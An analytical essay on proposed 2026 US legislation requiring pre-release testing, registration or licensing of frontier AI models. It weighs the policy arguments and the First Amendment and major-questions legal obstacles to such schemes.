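The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make early access for the NSA compulsory. A company would have to give the agency its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. It would also have to enter the model in a public registry. A new board within NIST would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered.

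After testing, the NSA would send the company "voluntary security guidance", which it could ignore. A company that broke the 21-day rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without that guidance, so the fine would depend partly on how quickly the NSA sent it. A company that had given access on time would owe nothing, even if the guidance never came.

Warner's bill would let a company avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning. The developer of an open-weight model could not do this.

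Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. Like the state laws, it would require a report on each new model by the day of its release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent, federally licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risks enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh them. The bill would not require a federal licence for models.

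The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect when the company received it, and would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic was not publicly given these in June 2026. A company could go ahead with a launch unless the Secretary acted.

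That power may be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk could qualify even if the harm is not near. A Secretary could argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon qualifies from the day its training ends.

The bill also lacks the whistleblower protection that its sponsors had included in an earlier draft, as the critique *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Anyone could confidentially report a serious incident to the government, but an employee who did so could lose their job.

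That earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law. This would have made the centre harder to abolish but given it no power over releases. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the centre would have developed voluntary standards under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into several bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

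In Senate negotiations, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a more direct power to block releases. They considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. They also debated a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

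Other proposals would regulate the product itself. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" that would let its developer shut it down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

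| Proposal | Duty before release | Could officials stop a launch? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Take part in Energy Department tests | Only if the developer fails to take part | No vote; the sponsors asked for one in September |
| Warner bill (S. 5061) | Give the NSA access 21 days ahead; register the model | No, but a late company faces daily fines | Stalled after a Republican objection |
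| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Publish a report; larger developers also file a statement | Yes, through an emergency order | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Show reasonable care if asked | Possibly, with a role for courts | No agreed text known |
| Kennedy bill | Build in a kill switch | Not through an approval process | Senator Rand Paul blocked fast passage on 16 September |

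Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner intends to continue. He and the other sponsors will soon have to reintroduce their bills, because bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

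### What the White House and OpenAI asked for

The legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would not require testing or approval before a model is released. The White House advised Congress against creating a new AI rulemaking body and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. It said the framework had to apply "uniformly across the United States", as quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Sen. Warner complained that the framework "lacks significant substance" in his office's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

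Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Such rules would not necessarily require a licence. Altman had gone further in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability.

### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. A fine would not undo a pandemic that a model helped someone start, for example. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that capabilities spread quickly. They discussed licensing as one way to make developers meet safety standards.

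The best reply is that a licence protects the public only if the test finds the danger. An agency that approves a dangerous model may also reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful. If a closed model is misused, suspending it quickly might prevent much of the harm at less cost than licensing, unless the first misuse was catastrophic.

Licensing would also correct weak incentives. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $2 billion by launching a model three months early, and the early launch adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the launch is bad for society. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it has a financial reason to launch.

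Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups made the related argument in a letter to Senate leaders that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment, but did not expressly ask for a licence.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes an alternative in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that would let developers release models without asking permission. Courts could award punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, and the law could require developers to carry insurance. Companies would then pay for some of the risk before a disaster. The punitive damages would work only if smaller accidents happened before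 a catastrophe and victims could prove what had caused them.

The case for prior permission is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them once they are released. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release this way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, replied that regulators should consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, which research had often failed to measure. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator could require a licence for open weights only when testing showed that they added a serious new danger.

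### The case against licensing

House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, worried about how far such rules might reach. When he blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

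Congress can address Paul's objection with a narrow definition and Johnson's with a fixed deadline. Developers already face delays, and with a statute they could at least know how long to expect. But as the chemical backlog shows, a deadline protects a company only if the law lets it go ahead when the agency is late.

Licensing might also protect the largest companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a similar argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Altman's support for licensing made some people suspect his motives. Trump, by contrast, warned in September 2026 that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders.

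The usual answer to Howard is to exempt smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for many of its duties. But a small company can also train a dangerous model. Congress could instead cover every dangerous model and use taxpayers' money to help small developers pay for the tests.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to decide which models to allow. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the government had the technical knowledge and institutions to license AI well. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department many new duties but no new money. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers instead, but companies would have to show them sensitive material. Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, had already objected to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade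 secrets, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. Thune has said Congress can deal with the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. A licence requirement could also apply to foreign models sold in the United States, so American companies would not be at a disadvantage at home. They could still lose customers abroad while they waited for a licence, and American users could download foreign weights. Only an agreement with China and other countries could fully answer this objection.

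An agency would also have no agreed safety standard to apply. The FRONTIER Act calls for comparing benefits and risks but gives no way to measure either. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first, and Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

This is a strong objection to licensing now but a weak one to compulsory testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the government collect evidence from every major model and then propose a standard. An agency that licensed models before such a standard existed would have to make one up case by case.

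### Prior restraint and the film censors

A licensing statute would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that stops people from speaking until an official approves. They generally prefer that the government punish unlawful speech afterward.

The leading case on licensing procedures concerned films. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state accepted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the scheme could suppress lawful films for too long. It required three safeguards:

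1. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or ask a court to stop the showing.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The drug approval system puts the burden of proof on the maker. Congress can do that because selling a drug is not speech. If releasing an AI model is speech, an "FDA for AI" that put the same burden on developers would be the easiest kind of licensing to challenge under the First Amendment.

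### Is releasing a model speech?

Courts have come closest to this question in cases about encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon under export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program's source code online. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* requires.

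Developers cannot rely on that opinion as precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later that year and agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The opinion was also limited to source code and did not hold that all software is speech.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do things, and the court said the government could regulate that function if the rule served a substantial interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules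 met that test.

A research paper that explains how a developer built a model is clearly speech, but it is less certain that the model's weights are. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand the idea they express. A court might still give some protection to publishing weights, because researchers study them and share them to communicate their results.

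Access to a closed model looks more like a service. Its developer could argue that the model's answers are speech and that users have a right to receive them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case, though other judges may disagree.

The government's reason for refusing permission could matter as much as the product. A rule against models that break into computers without instructions targets what the software does, whereas a court would probably strike down a rule against models that give "misleading" political answers, because it targets ideas. A rule against models that help with biological weapons falls between the two, because the model causes harm by giving someone information.

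Courts don't always require the full *Freedman* procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large park events that lacked this procedure, because the rule did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants needed access to a court.

Congress should include stronger safeguards because it cannot know which test a court would apply. The statute should define the dangerous capabilities narrowly, prohibit decisions based on the viewpoints in a model's output, and require written reasons. It should also allow a judge to examine classified evidence in private.

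If Congress gave the agency 30 days and a developer applied on 1 March 2027, the agency would have until 31 March to approve the model or ask a judge to block it. In court, the agency would have to prove the danger. If it did nothing by the deadline, the developer could launch. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no such timetable. The Senate negotiators' idea of involving federal courts would fit *Freedman* better, particularly if the government had to go to court first.

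### Looking for the power in an older statute

A President who could not get a bill through Congress might claim that an existing statute allows licensing. Courts have become wary of such claims. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it can exercise a new power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity production away from coal.

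An earlier case about tobacco is a closer parallel. In the 1990s the FDA claimed that its general power over drugs and devices covered cigarettes, because nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court rejected this claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), noting that the agency had long denied having this power and that Congress had passed separate laws on tobacco. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products in 2009.

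Lawyers for an AI developer could make a similar argument. They could quote the White House official who said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", and point out that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

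Emergency powers may not help either. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three relied on an ordinary reading of the statute, so a developer might win even before judges who dislike the doctrine.

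The government would have a better argument under export law, because the 2018 Act clearly allows controls on some technology and judges often defer to the President on national security. But that argument would not apply to a release limited to Americans.

A judge could also count the unsuccessful bills on AI testing against the government. The Court noted in *West Virginia* that Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt a scheme like the EPA's, and in *Youngstown* that Congress had rejected the amendment on seizures. However, Congress often fails to vote on a bill for reasons that have little to do with its merits.
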